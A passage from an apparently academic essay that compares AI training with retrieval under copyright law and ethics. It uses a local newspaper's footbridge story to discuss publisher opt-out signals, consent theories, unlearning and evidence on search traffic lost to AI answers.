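Criticising the opinion's economics, the competition-law scholar Thibault Schrepel (2026) found in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* that 34 of its 239 points make claims about markets, prices or substitution, and that 18 of those 34 cite no source. Szpunar states, for example, that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce the revenue from it. Five competition authorities have examined the dealings between publishers and Google since 2020, and the opinion cites none of them.

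Schrepel accepts that an unsourced premise can be correct, but he mainly disputes Szpunar's premise that his interpretation leaves publishers in "a strong bargaining position" towards chatbot providers because chatbots need news articles to answer questions about the news. Schrepel replies that bargaining strength depends on what each side loses if the talks fail. A publisher that blocks Google's crawlers may lose its place in the search results that bring it most of its readers, while a chatbot provider that loses one publisher can use another. Szpunar himself had cited the link between blocking and search results a few points earlier, as his reason for rejecting implied consent.

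The two passages are hard to reconcile for Google. The objection is weaker for a chatbot company without a large search engine, since a publisher loses little by refusing it. The Courier's position is mixed, because a chatbot may have no other source on the footbridge, but few people ask about it. Szpunar's Belgian opinion offers a partial remedy. He concluded that a member state may set up supervised negotiations and require online services to share the information needed to work out a price. However, neither side would have to sign a contract, and publishers would have to remain free to refuse.

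### Which difference carries the distinction

Szpunar's conditions for training and online use don't mention a model's weights, although his line between the two looks like the line between changing the weights and leaving them alone. For retrieval, he asks whether the article's wording reaches a reader and whether the company accessed the article lawfully. For training, he asks whether access was lawful and whether the publisher has opted out. Lawful access and opt-outs are matters of permission, which can't be determined by inspecting the technology.

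The other differences matter little, although how long a copy lasts affects whether an exception applies, since TDM copies must not outlast their purpose and temporary copies must be brief. Naming the source doesn't help a system under the test for retrieval, because a link to the Courier doesn't make a near-copy of its story any less similar. Whether the story can be removed afterwards doesn't matter either. On the usual reading, an opt-out stops later copying but doesn't oblige a developer to remove a story from a model it has already trained.

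Because the standard depends on the answer's wording rather than the model's weights, it applies without difficulty to several designs that blur the technical distinction between retrieval and training. If a chatbot takes gradient steps on the Courier's page during a conversation and then restores its weights, or turns the page into an adapter for a single reply, its answer has to meet the same standard as any other retrieved answer.

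It is harder to say whether the press publishers' right covers an answer generated from a model's weights. If a model has memorised the footbridge story and writes it out, the user gets the same text as from a retrieved near-copy. But the right covers only online uses, and training isn't one. A court would have to decide whether sending the answer over the internet counts as an online use. The reporter's copyright has no such limit, so the reporter could sue even if the newspaper couldn't.

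Training on search logs could fall outside the opt-out. Suppose the Courier has opted out of training, and a company lawfully fetches the footbridge story to answer a reader's question. If the company later copies the fetched passage into a training set, it makes a new copy for training, which the opt-out forbids. If it trains only on the answer, which says in new words that the bridge closes on 3 March, it copies no protected text at that stage, so that step doesn't require the exception that the opt-out removes.

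## Opt-out signals that separate training from retrieval

A publisher's refusal to let companies train on its work counts in Europe only if the refusal is in a form software can read. Someone therefore has to define the boundary between training and retrieval in terms a crawler can process. Companies and standards engineers have tried several times, and each attempt has defined it differently.

### Rules for crawlers

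The oldest tool is robots.txt. It consists of groups of rules, and each group opens with a crawler's name and then lists the paths that crawler may or may not fetch. The Courier's choice for OpenAI looks like this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /
```

These lines only control fetching. Google said in an October 2026 video that the standard covers crawling, not what a company does with the page afterwards, according to Southern's *Google's Illyes* (2026). The Courier can separate training from search only because OpenAI has promised to use a different crawler name for each purpose. Anthropic has made a similar promise about its three crawlers.

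The method requires a site to know the name of every training crawler, and new ones keep appearing. It also fails when a company uses the same crawlers to collect pages for several purposes, as Google does.

### One switch at Google

Google lets sites opt out through Google-Extended, a name they can put in robots.txt although no separate crawler uses it. As Rijo explains in *Explaining Google-Extended* (2026), a site that disallows it tells Google not to train Gemini models on the pages its crawlers collect, or use those pages to ground answers in the Gemini app and on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for developers. The site keeps its place in ordinary search results.

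Google-Extended therefore provides the control over use that robots.txt lacked, and it does not affect fetching. But it applies a single setting to the two uses that the Courier wants to separate.

Google-Extended also has no effect on AI Overviews or on AI Mode, the conversational version of Google's search. Those have a separate switch in Search Console, Google's dashboard for site owners. PPC Land reports that Google launched a test version of the switch in June 2026, by which time the UK's Competition and Markets Authority had imposed a binding requirement. Turning the switch off removes a site from the AI answers in search without changing its ordinary ranking, but it doesn't affect training. Google's controls therefore separate the Gemini app from Search.

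The news site thekeyword.co reports that the British regulator also required separate opt-outs for training and for fine-tuning. Publishers had pressed for the fine-tuning opt-out because they feared that, even after they refused grounding, Google could still use their articles indirectly through retrieval-augmented fine-tuning or distillation.

In 2023, Microsoft let sites use two existing page tags, NOCACHE and NOARCHIVE, to limit what it did with their content. The same tags governed both chatbot answers and the training of Microsoft's models (*Announcing new options for webmasters to control usage of their content*).

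### A shared vocabulary

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group called AI Preferences in early 2025 to define categories of use that every company would interpret the same way. The European code of practice for AI developers was part of the reason, according to *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026) by Alissa Cooper, director of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre.

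In June 2025, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2025) listed five categories: text and data mining, AI training, generative AI training, search, and AI inference, meaning the use of a text as input to a trained model. These categories were close to the usual distinction between training and retrieval.

Two objections followed. The first was that AI is a technique, not a purpose. A spam filter, a translation tool and a chatbot may all use it, and a publisher has no reason to feel the same way about all three. The second was that search engines train models to rank pages, so a site could not consistently refuse all AI training and ask to appear in search results. At a meeting in Zürich in October 2025, the group turned to categories based on output, meaning what an application gives its users.

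By August 2026 only two categories were left. Keller and Thomson defined training as using an asset (a digital file, such as the Courier's page) "to modify the learned parameters" of a model that generates content. They defined search as using an asset in an application whose main purpose is "to select assets and direct users to the location of those assets". Search results had to link to the original, excerpts had to help users judge whether a result was relevant, and summaries didn't count as search. The August version had no category for AI answers, so the Courier could not have used it to express a preference about chatbots that retrieve its story.

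The group met in person at the end of August, and the September version, which is still current, brought the missing category back. Keller and Thomson call it "AI Use" and define it as "using an asset as input to a generative AI model", unless the user directly provided the asset. A site can answer yes or no for each category, and silence counts as "unknown". The Courier would write:

`train-ai=n, ai-use=y, search=y`

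The editors say that the text doesn't reflect consensus. Alissa Cooper describes the training definition as close to agreed, the search definition as mostly agreed, and the category for AI answers as still contentious.

### Applying the definitions to the footbridge story

The table applies both versions to uses of the Courier's article, and several of the entries are judgement calls.

| Use of the article | August 2026 version | September 2026 version |
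|---|---|---|
| Pretraining or fine-tuning a chatbot | Training | Training |
| Page of links with short excerpts | Search | Search |
| Chatbot answer from the retrieved article | No category | AI use |
| Gradient steps during one conversation, then a reset | Training | Training |
| Adapter generated for one answer | Probably training | Probably training |
| Trained cache | Training or no category | Training or AI use |
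| Distillation into a student model | Probably training | Probably training |
| Training on an old answer about the bridge | Unclear | Unclear |

Keller and Thomson say that the categories describe "concrete, observable outcomes" and avoid the internal details of systems. This is true of the search category, because anyone can check whether a results page has a link and a short excerpt. But the training category concerns an internal detail, the model's learned parameters, and an outsider who reads an answer can't tell whether the company changed them.

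The definition of training doesn't mention gradient descent or require the change to last, so an adapter made from the footbridge story for one answer probably counts as training, although a company could argue that add-on weights leave the model's own parameters unchanged. Generating a short cache instead would be AI use. If the adapter does count as training, the Courier's `train-ai=n` would forbid it and permit the cache, even if both led to the same answer with the same link.

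The trained cache is harder to classify, because its numbers are certainly learned, but it is debatable whether they are parameters of the model. The September version covers it either way, because the developer feeds the story into the model to build the cache, which is AI use if it isn't training. But the Courier has allowed one and refused the other, so whether it has consented depends on whether the numbers count as parameters.

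With distillation, the wording favours the publisher, because a company that puts the story in the teacher's context is also using it to modify the student. That reading is harder to defend when the company trains on a saved answer instead, because the answer is a different asset. Keller and Thomson include no rule that extends the Courier's preference to text that a model wrote from the Courier's page.

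Other parts of the vocabulary matter as well:

- Permission for search includes permission to train models for search, and it overrides a refusal of AI training. The company may use those models and their outputs only for search, so it can't put them into its chatbot.
- Training a program that only classifies or ranks doesn't count as AI training. Ross Intelligence's legal search engine would therefore fall outside the category, although its copying was not fair use.
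- The editors have not decided whether a user who pastes a web address has "directly provided" the page. If so, a site's refusal of AI use would not apply to agents that fetch a page on request, which is how Perplexity describes its own.
- A developer that distributes a model might have to pass on the preferences attached to its training data. Whether this rule stays in the text is undecided.

### The shared training token

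On 30 October 2026, Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, proposed a quicker route. In Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, a site writes an ordinary robots.txt group but puts the name of a use where the name of a crawler would go. If the Courier wants to refuse training on everything except its press releases, it adds:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-releases/
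```

Kelley uses this form because many existing crawlers can read it, whereas Google's software, for example, discards any robots.txt line it doesn't recognise. The proposal takes its definition of training from the working group's vocabulary and contains nothing about search or AI answers. A general rule for all crawlers doesn't trigger it, so no robots.txt file written before the proposal expresses a preference under it, as Sasson notes in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* (2026).

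Kelley's proposal has no formal standing at the IETF, where anyone can submit such a document and people submit more than 1,000 a year. But Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced their support on the same day, and that Kelley told the working group Anthropic had started building it. Alissa Cooper thinks this support may make the token a standard in practice whatever the IETF decides. That would also matter in Europe, where companies that signed the code of practice have promised to obey widely used signals.

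The companies don't all mean the same thing by it. The table combines their announced dates with their existing controls.

| Company | Start date | What a refusal through the token covers | How a site refuses AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None given | Training | Blocks the search and user-request crawlers |
| Google | Early 2027 | Gemini training, and grounding in the Gemini app and Vertex AI | Google-Extended for those products, Search Console for AI Overviews and AI Mode |
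| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | Training | Separate grounding preference for each page |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | "Foundational generative AI training" | Blocks OAI-SearchBot |

If a site refuses training through the token, Google will treat it as also disallowing Google-Extended, unless the site already has a rule for Google-Extended. By refusing training this way, the Courier would lose its links in the Gemini app. Sasson suggests that sites wanting to appear there should explicitly allow Google-Extended. But that also permits training, and Sasson found no way in Google's crawler documentation to refuse training and keep grounding.

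Microsoft, by contrast, now separates them. It told site owners that they could choose "training, grounding, or both" and stay in Bing's search results (Schwartz, *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls*, 2026). Grounding is allowed by default. A setting called DisallowExtended lets Microsoft's own products, such as Copilot, use a page for answers, but keeps the page out of Web IQ, a grounding service that Microsoft sells to other businesses. The setting became more relevant in November, when Microsoft opened Web IQ to all customers of Azure, its cloud platform (Dobler, *Microsoft gibt die Agenten-Suche Web IQ für Azure-Kunden frei*, 2026). A publisher may well accept a Copilot answer that links to its page but object to Microsoft selling the same page to other companies' chatbots. Both uses are retrieval, so the publisher can't express that preference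 through a two-way split between training and retrieval.

NOARCHIVE and NOCACHE stop working as AI controls on 1 March 2027. Even before then, Microsoft ignores these tags across a whole site once it finds either of its new preferences anywhere on that site. A publisher that converts its pages a few at a time would therefore open the unconverted pages to grounding.

OpenAI's wording may be narrower than the proposal's. Its *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* refers to "foundational" training without defining the word. If the word means only pretraining, OpenAI could fine-tune a model on retrieved stories, or distil them, without going against a site's refusal. The proposal's vocabulary covers both, since any change to a generative model's parameters counts as training. OpenAI has said it will give more details when it implements the signal, and that its existing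 crawler rules will stay in force.

Alissa Cooper's main criticism is that the proposal has no matching signal for search. The vocabulary already defines search, and two of the companies supporting the token hold almost the entire web search market. They could have added a few lines to let sites allow search and refuse training.

### Do companies obey the signals?

There is little evidence on how often AI crawlers check for opt-out signals. ScalePost, a company that tracks AI crawlers, counted roughly 1 billion requests in 30 days from the crawlers of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to more than 50 publisher properties. Only 0.15% of the requests were for robots.txt files, according to *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

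The figure isn't good evidence of disobedience. It comes to 1.5 million requests for robots.txt, or nearly 1,000 a day for each property if they were spread evenly. A crawler doesn't need to reread the file before every page, so this is easily enough for four companies to keep up with changes. But the average doesn't rule out a crawler that never reads the file, and a crawler that reads the rules may still break them.

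Critics of the token mostly object to what the companies have left out. Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that represents publishers, called it "window dressing". He noted that the companies haven't promised to stop buying material from other firms' scrapers or using archives such as Common Crawl. A developer that takes the footbridge story from Common Crawl never visits the Courier's site, so it would have to look up the Courier's preferences separately. Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition that works on standards for publishers, objects that the proposal treats training as permitted unless a site refuses. The vocabulary itself doesn't specify a default. Meta has not committed to the token.

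Compliance with the token is also harder to check than compliance with an ordinary crawler rule. If GPTBot fetches the footbridge story after the Courier has blocked that crawler, the visit appears in the Courier's server log. A crawler that honours the token may still fetch the page, because the token only restricts how the company uses it afterwards, so the log looks the same whether or not the company keeps the story out of training.

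The Courier has to keep the crawler out to prevent copying, through robots.txt if the company complies with it or by blocking the crawler on the Courier's own network if it doesn't.

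## Learning from a work, consulting it, and consent

The Courier can refuse a use through signals such as robots.txt, but its refusal matters morally only if the company needed permission. A developer might say that nobody needs permission to learn from a published article.

To test that claim and the competing ones, suppose a resident asks three chatbots when the Aldermoor footbridge closes, and all three reply, "On 3 March, for repairs." The trained chatbot has the date in its weights because its developer trained it on the Courier's story. The retrieving chatbot fetches the story and takes the date from it. The distilled student learned the date from a teacher model that had the story in its context, but the student's training data contained none of the reporter's sentences.

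### Learning as people do

The best-known defence of training compares it with reading. Lemley and Casey (2021), in *Fair Learning*, point out that copyright restricts copying, distribution and public performance, but lets anyone read an article, discuss it and pass on its facts. A person can do this without making a copy, but software has to copy the whole page before it can process any of it. If that copy infringes, whoever owns the wording also controls software's access to the facts and ideas, which copyright leaves free. They conclude that copying should normally be lawful if its purpose is to reach those facts and ideas. For example, a self-driving car's software trains on photographs of stop signs to recognise the signs, and the photographer's choice of lighting is irrelevant to that purpose.

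They are less sure about systems that train on expression to produce more of it, such as one that writes songs in the style of Ariana Grande. Even there, they lean toward protecting the learning and judging the output separately, since people learn music by singing other people's songs. They don't have the same doubt about most text generators, because such a system only needs examples of how words follow one another in ordinary conversation. A developer can't easily make that argument if it picks books for the quality of their prose, as Alsup assumed Anthropic had done.

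The comparison fits retrieval at least as well as training. Lemley and Casey think Texaco should have won its case over photocopied journal articles, because its scientists wanted the graphs and data. The scientists were consulting the articles, and a chatbot that fetches the footbridge story for the closure date is also copying a work to get facts from it. The argument therefore justifies the copying by all three chatbots, and retrieval is the easiest case. It gives no reason to treat training more leniently than retrieval.

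Brauneis (2024), in *Copyright and the Training of Human Authors and Generative Machines*, objects that the law gives people no general immunity for copying in order to learn, and that human authors pay, directly or indirectly, for most of the works they learn from. They buy books, borrow copies that a library bought, or look at adverts. A resident who reads the story on the Courier's free site sees its adverts, but a crawler that collects the same page does not. *Unfair Learning* (2025) argues that if the reasons for exempting AI are good, people can use them too, and then hardly anyone would need to pay for a copyrighted work again.

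Lemley and Casey accept part of this, because they want both people and machines to be free to learn. But they make an exception for uses that directly interfere with a work's core market. This exception would presumably stop a student from copying a textbook, because students are the people who buy it. It is also a problem for the retrieving chatbot, because residents who want to know when the bridge closes are the Courier's core market.

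A model is also an unusual learner because a company owns it, runs many copies of it at once and charges for access, whereas a resident who has read the story can tell a few neighbours. The copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg rejects the comparison with human learning and stresses how much machines copy, according to the Copyright Alliance's *Comparing AI Training to Human Learning Is Cartoonishly Absurd*. Brauneis thinks copyright leaves reading unrestricted because it assumes readers have human limits.

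The usual reply is to regulate a model's output and leave the learning alone, as an essay published by the Foundation for American Innovation (2025) recommends. This reply has merit, because scale and ownership hurt nobody until someone uses the model, and even Brauneis has some sympathy for unlicensed training that only tests whether a technology works. But a company that gives this reply concedes that its product needs a separate defence.

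Scale doesn't separate the three chatbots either. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* proposes a new right over AI training because these systems can process so much information. Such a right would cover the trained chatbot and probably the distilled student, but not the retrieving chatbot, which can give the same answer to just as many people.

Some philosophers look instead at the learner's moral standing. Bozenhard (2026), in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training*, discusses an argument by James McIntyre that begins with a broad right, like a patent, to control who may learn from a work. Freedom of thought would usually override that right when the learner is human, but a model has no freedom of thought to protect, so the right would still apply. McIntyre doubts that creators have so broad a right. Bozenhard suggests another reason to treat models differently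 from people, which is that people answer for what they do with other people's work. Readers can praise James Joyce for what he made of the *Odyssey*, or demand an explanation from a plagiarist, but neither makes sense with a model.

The natural objection is that the developer can be held responsible for the model. Bozenhard replies that responsibility might then be spread across too many people. That isn't convincing when one company chose the training data. The Munich court held OpenAI responsible in GEMA's case over song lyrics without identifying an individual engineer at fault. Bozenhard also leaves open what property right would follow from the idea.

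The resident's freedom of thought does count. When the retrieving chatbot copies the Courier's page, she has just asked about the bridge, and her freedom to look things up is a reason to allow the copy. The developer made its training copy before anyone had asked anything, and the distilled student's teacher was answering invented questions. On this point, the case for allowing a system to consult a work is somewhat stronger than the case for allowing training on it.

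### Speaking in someone else's name

According to Drassinower (2011), in *A Note on Incentives, Rights, and the Public Domain in Copyright Law*, both sides in most North American copyright debates assume that the law exists to encourage people to create, and they disagree mainly about how much protection does that best. On this view, whether a developer should need the Courier's permission depends on whether the Courier would report less without that requirement. Drassinower thinks that evidence about incentives cannot settle what copyright is for.

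Drassinower's own account, in *What's Wrong with Copying?* (2015), treats a work as an act of communication and infringement as taking over another person's speech without authority. Immanuel Kant made a similar argument in 1785, objecting that an unauthorised publisher makes an author speak to the public without the author's consent. On Drassinower's account, an author's rights extend only to uses that communicate the work. They must also leave room for other people's speech, including copying needed to reply, according to York University's *Prof Drassinower On “Copyright Infringement As Compelled Speech”*.

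The Courier's reporter addresses the people of Aldermoor. The copies in a training file, an index or a model's context are not addressed to anyone, so they don't wrong the reporter as a speaker, however long a company keeps them. An answer is different because somebody reads it. A company speaks for itself when its chatbot gives the closure date in new words, but it uses the reporter's speech when the chatbot prints the reporter's paragraphs. None of the three companies does wrong by replying "On 3 March, for repairs." If the trained chatbot had memorised the article and printed it, its company would commit the same wrong as one whose chatbot copied the page a second before printing it.

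The argument also gives an odd result in the dolphin case. Gemini presented an invented pool as part of an article on a named website. For Szpunar, the invention helped Google because it made the answer less like the article. But if copying is compelled speech, attributing to a publisher something it never wrote seems at least as bad as repeating what it did write. This complaint applies most to chatbots that name their sources, and retrieving chatbots are the ones that usually do.

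Brauneis objects that copyright protects a work's value for learning as well as its value as entertainment. Training uses the learning value even if nobody reads the copy. The speech account also has the harsh consequence that if chatbots drove every local paper out of business by repeating only the facts, no author would have suffered a wrong that copyright recognises.

Drassinower can answer that authors' rights and the public domain have the same source, so a resident's freedom to repeat the closure date is as basic as the reporter's right to the paragraphs. That is a good reason to let anyone repeat facts, but it doesn't show that training is fair, because a company can wrong a writer without taking over the writer's speech.

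### Labour and desert

Many artists call AI training theft. Goetze (2024), in *AI Art is Theft*, interprets this as theft of labour, since no paintings have been physically taken and memorised copies are too uncommon to explain the complaint. The argument comes from John Locke, who held that people own themselves and therefore their labour, and that when they mix it with materials nobody owns, they own the result. A writer's materials are language, ideas and facts, so the Courier's reporter owns the story. A developer who trains on it without permission is like a baker who makes a cake from stolen grain, whose work doesn't entitle him to the cake.

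Robert Nozick questioned the step about mixing, because someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea loses the juice and doesn't gain the sea. Goetze sets that problem aside for a more pressing one. Artists constantly borrow from each other, so if taking from a work without permission is theft, nearly all art is theft.

Part of the answer draws on Locke's condition that anyone taking from a commons must leave "enough, and as good" for others. Goetze admits that the condition doesn't apply directly, because using a picture doesn't use it up. On this argument, AI image generators instead use up artists' opportunities to earn a living. They draw on billions of works at once and produce new ones faster than any artist could, while the gains go to companies that were already rich.

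This harm is real, but it doesn't depend on whose work went into the model. A developer who trained only on licensed and public-domain pictures might take just as many commissions from illustrators, and hand weavers lost their trade to power looms that weren't made from their cloth. Goetze agrees that royalties wouldn't fix the unfair distribution. The argument that training is theft depends on the artists' lack of consent.

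It makes little difference to Locke's condition whether a company trains a model on the footbridge story or has the model look it up. Either way, the Courier still has its article, and any rival can still report the closure.

What the reporter deserves for the work separates retrieval from training more clearly. The story is a very small part of any training mix, and a model trained without it would write just as well. The reporter's individual claim on the trained chatbot is therefore tiny, although writers collectively have an enormous one, since there would be no model without them. The retrieving chatbot might have no answer if its index lacked the story, because its reply depends on the evening one reporter spent at a council meeting. The distilled student's reply depends on that evening too, even if its training file contains none of the reporter's wording. If labour earns a claim,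 the reporter has a stronger claim under lookup and distillation than under training, yet Goetze's charge of theft concerns training.

The weakness of the reporter's claim is that nobody owns a fact like the closure date. In 1991 the US Supreme Court rejected the idea that effort alone earns copyright. Goetze's argument is ethical, so a court can't refute it, but an ethical claim to be paid for finding something out is still different from a right to stop others repeating it.

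### What the author agreed to

*Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues, 2025), based on interviews with 20 artists, designers, writers and programmers, reports that consent is one of creative workers' main complaints, along with credit and payment. But artists don't ask each other for permission before learning from a picture, so why should a developer have to?

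Goetze answers that the expectations differ. Artists who share work online know that other people will take inspiration from it, and most accept this. They had no such understanding with companies that collect pictures by the billion. Similarly, someone might happily tell friends about a new job on social media but object when the platform passes the news to advertisers.

Goetze cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, whose theory of contextual integrity, developed as an account of privacy, generalises the point. On this theory, the setting in which someone shares information determines the norms for passing it on. These norms depend on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is and the terms on which it is shared. For example, a doctor can properly pass a patient's remark to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. The table applies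 the theory to the footbridge story, where the recipient and the terms matter most.

| What happens to the story | Who receives it | What the Courier gets in return | Does it fit what a local paper could expect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A resident opens the page | The resident | A reader, who sees its name and adverts | Yes |
| A search engine lists it | People who search | A link that brings readers | Yes, by long custom |
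| The retrieving chatbot answers from it | The person who asked | A link that the person may ignore | Partly |
| A developer trains on it | The developer, and indirectly every user | Nothing | No |
| A developer distils it after fetching it | The developer, and indirectly every user | Perhaps one link, for the original fetch | No, and the paper probably can't tell |

An author who published to be read and to be found by search did not clearly agree to either of the newer uses, training and retrieval by a chatbot. Retrieval is closer to what the Courier expected, because the chatbot passes news to someone who wants it. The theory also applies to someone copyright does not cover, the angry resident quoted in the story, who agreed to appear in the local paper but may not want a chatbot to repeat the quotation for years.

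One objection is that a theory based on settled expectations will condemn anything new, as it would have condemned web search. Nissenbaum presumes in favor of the old norms, but accepts that a new practice can displace them if it serves the purposes of the setting better. A local paper exists to tell people what the council has decided. Answering the resident's question serves that purpose, at least while the paper can still afford a reporter, but training a general-purpose model hardly does.

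A developer can also argue that expectations have changed because every publisher now knows about AI crawlers, but publishers who learned about them often seem to have refused them. Open Future's *AI and Creative Labor* summarises a 2024 study by Longpre and colleagues of the sites behind C4, a widely used collection of web text. Within about a year, the share of C4's most actively maintained and critical sources that robots.txt closed completely rose from almost nothing to more than 28%. The sharp rise began in autumn 2023, around the time OpenAI and Google explained how to block their crawlers.

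Sites' silence before then can't have been consent, because they had no published way to refuse and many didn't know what they would be refusing. The silence of the other 72% is harder to interpret. Some owners may not mind, while others may not have heard of the option to refuse or may not believe that refusing works. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026), from researchers at Sony AI, notes that many content owners don't trust developers to respect their preferences. Some owners refuse even where refusing has little legal effect. According to *Don't train your model on my novel*, a sizeable minority of recent novels have a notice on the copyright page forbidding AI training.

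McIntyre also compares a website to an art gallery, an argument he prefers to the one about freedom of thought. A gallery may ban cameras and still admit visitors, so a site may block training crawlers and still admit readers. This supports the Courier's choice to treat the two crawlers differently. Bozenhard objects that the right to refuse belongs to the gallery, and most artists have little power over galleries. Meta trains on public Instagram and Facebook posts going back to 2007, and many artists can't afford to leave. Likewise, the Courier's reporter doesn't write its robots.txt file. The gallery comparison also covers only access. A gallery can keep a camera out, but the Courier has let the search crawler in and objects to one thing the company might do with the copies afterwards.

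### Taking consent back

Suppose the Courier agreed to both retrieval and training and now regrets it. The retrieving chatbot loses access to the story soon after the Courier leaves the index, but the trained chatbot keeps what it learned unless its developer retrains it.

Researchers have therefore looked for ways to remove the effect of a text from finished weights, which they call unlearning. The simplest is to run training backwards on the text, moving each weight in the direction that raises the loss:

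θ(new) = θ(old) + η · ∇L

The miniature model shows why this doesn't restore the old weights. One training step raised the probability of "bridge" from 0.2 to 0.36. A backward step of the same size lowers it only to 0.23, because the software computes the push from the changed scores, which makes it weaker than the original (0.64 instead of 0.8). A second backward step overshoots, to 0.12. The developer of the miniature knows that the right answer is 0.2, but nobody knows what a real model's weights would have been without the story unless somebody trains the model without it, which unlearning is meant to avoid.

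Backward steps also damage other abilities that depend on the same weights. Lowering the probability of "bridge" after "The council voted to close the" makes the model worse at other sentences about councils and bridges. Practical methods therefore add training on other text to repair the damage.

Success is hard to verify as well. A model may stop giving the date when asked directly but still give it when the question is reworded, or after a little further training. Similarly, when Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 405B, it again produced book text that instruction training had suppressed, which shows that a model can keep a text it has stopped producing.

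Consent is safer to give, or to presume, when it can be withdrawn. If a search service includes the Courier without asking, the newspaper can opt out later and lose little, but if a developer trains on it without asking, a later refusal affects only future models. This is a reason to ask first for training and to accept an opt-out for retrieval.

Defenders of training can reply that publishing has always been irreversible. The Courier can't make its readers forget the closure date, and an author can't recall a book from people's shelves. Lemley and Casey add that asking first is impractical because the works in a training set have millions of owners, and if developers had to ask them all, nobody could build the system.

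How much irreversibility matters depends on what remains in the model. The footbridge story probably leaves only a faint effect on billions of numbers and perhaps one date, which the Courier never owned. For *Harry Potter* in Llama 3.1 70B, nearly the whole book remains, in files that anyone could download and nobody can recall. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers can retire a model and leave the story out of the next one, so the effect may last only a few years. FlexOlmo and SILO make withdrawal possible, so a developer who puts everything into one set of weights has chosen a design that can't easily remove a work when its owner withdraws consent.

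The distilled student is the hardest to correct, because deleting the story from the search index does not change the student, and the company may have no record that the story was ever in the teacher's context.

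## Substitution, credit and payment

Whether training and retrieval harm authors differently also depends on what happens after the copying. A company that asked for the Courier's consent may still have taken most of its readers, while one that never asked may have done the paper no harm. The best evidence concerns lost readers.

### Visits lost to AI answers

Most of the measurements concern Google's AI Overviews, which are a form of retrieval. Pew Research Center (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links*, examined 68,879 Google searches made in March 2025 by 900 American adults who had agreed to share their browsing. People clicked an ordinary result on 15% of the pages without a summary and on 8% of the pages with one. They clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of the pages that had one. But Google shows summaries mostly for certain kinds of search, including 60% of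 those that began with a question word. People making those searches may be less likely to click anyway, for example if they only want a date, so we can't tell how much of the gap the summaries caused.

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, got round this by assigning people at random. They recruited 1,065 American Chrome users, who installed a browser extension for two weeks in early 2026. The extension deleted every Overview for one group, moving the other results up to fill the space, and changed nothing for a control group. On searches that triggered an Overview, the control group clicked through to outside sites 0.38 times per search, 38% less than the 0.61 for the group without Overviews. The two groups behaved alike on other searches. The effect came almost entirely from Overviews at the very top of the page, and people without Overviews were just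 as satisfied with their searches.

Overviews appeared on about 42% of the searches, so the overall loss is 0.42 × 0.23, or about 0.1 clicks per search. That is around 15% of the roughly 0.62 unpaid clicks per search to outside sites, and the share will grow if Google shows Overviews more often.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, measured the loss at one publisher, Wikipedia. Google gave Overviews to all American users in May 2024 but didn't bring them to the European Union until 2025. The researchers compared search visits to about 500,000 English articles with visits to the German and French versions of the same articles. English visits fell by about 5% relative to both, or roughly 100 million visits a month. An earlier version of the paper estimated a loss of about 15%, which other papers still quote. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's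 traffic comes from the United States, and Google showed Overviews on only some searches, so the loss on searches with an Overview was probably larger.

Figures from publishers and the companies that serve them are far worse. Chartbeat, which measures audiences for news sites, reported that Google referrals to hundreds of publishers fell 40% between July 2025 and July 2026 (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%*). DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, told the British competition regulator that click-through rates had fallen by up to 89%. Google replies that overall click volume is "relatively stable" (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*).

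Publishers benefit from reporting large traffic losses, and their totals include losses from every cause. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) describes a drop in visits to news sites after early 2023, a year before Overviews existed. After May 2024, direct visits fell along with visits from search. Readers who type in a newspaper's address never see an Overview, so Overviews can't explain the fall in direct visits.

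### Competition from a trained model

A trained model can draw readers away from websites without retrieving anything. ChatGPT had no web search when OpenAI launched it in November 2022, so in its first months it could only have drawn readers away with what was in its weights. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan review research on that period, which found that programmers asked fewer questions on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site. Among recently created, popular Wikipedia articles, those that most resembled ChatGPT's output lost more views than the rest. These before-and-after comparisons are weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, but the link between similarity and lost views suggests that the chatbot was replacing particular pages.

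The two uses therefore threaten different kinds of writing. A model whose training ended before the council voted can't supply the footbridge's closing date, so only a chatbot that retrieves can draw readers away from the Courier that week. Both uses can draw readers away from a reference article on how footbridges work.

Market dilution is a different kind of harm. If someone uses a trained model to publish 500 pages a day about Aldermoor, with recipes, walks and council news, residents searching for local news have to find the Courier among them, and advertisers can pay less to reach the same people. No single page replaces the footbridge story, and there would be just as many pages if the developer had left that story out of the training data. All local writers share the loss, and none can trace it to the copying of their own work.

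The evidence for dilution is much weaker than the evidence on clicks, which is why the theory failed under the fourth fair use factor in *Kadrey*. Bruni, in *Training on Trial*, adds that the theory fits awkwardly with a law that protects expression but not style. A good test would compare sales in genres where AI-written books have multiplied with sales in genres where they haven't.

### How well retrieval gives credit

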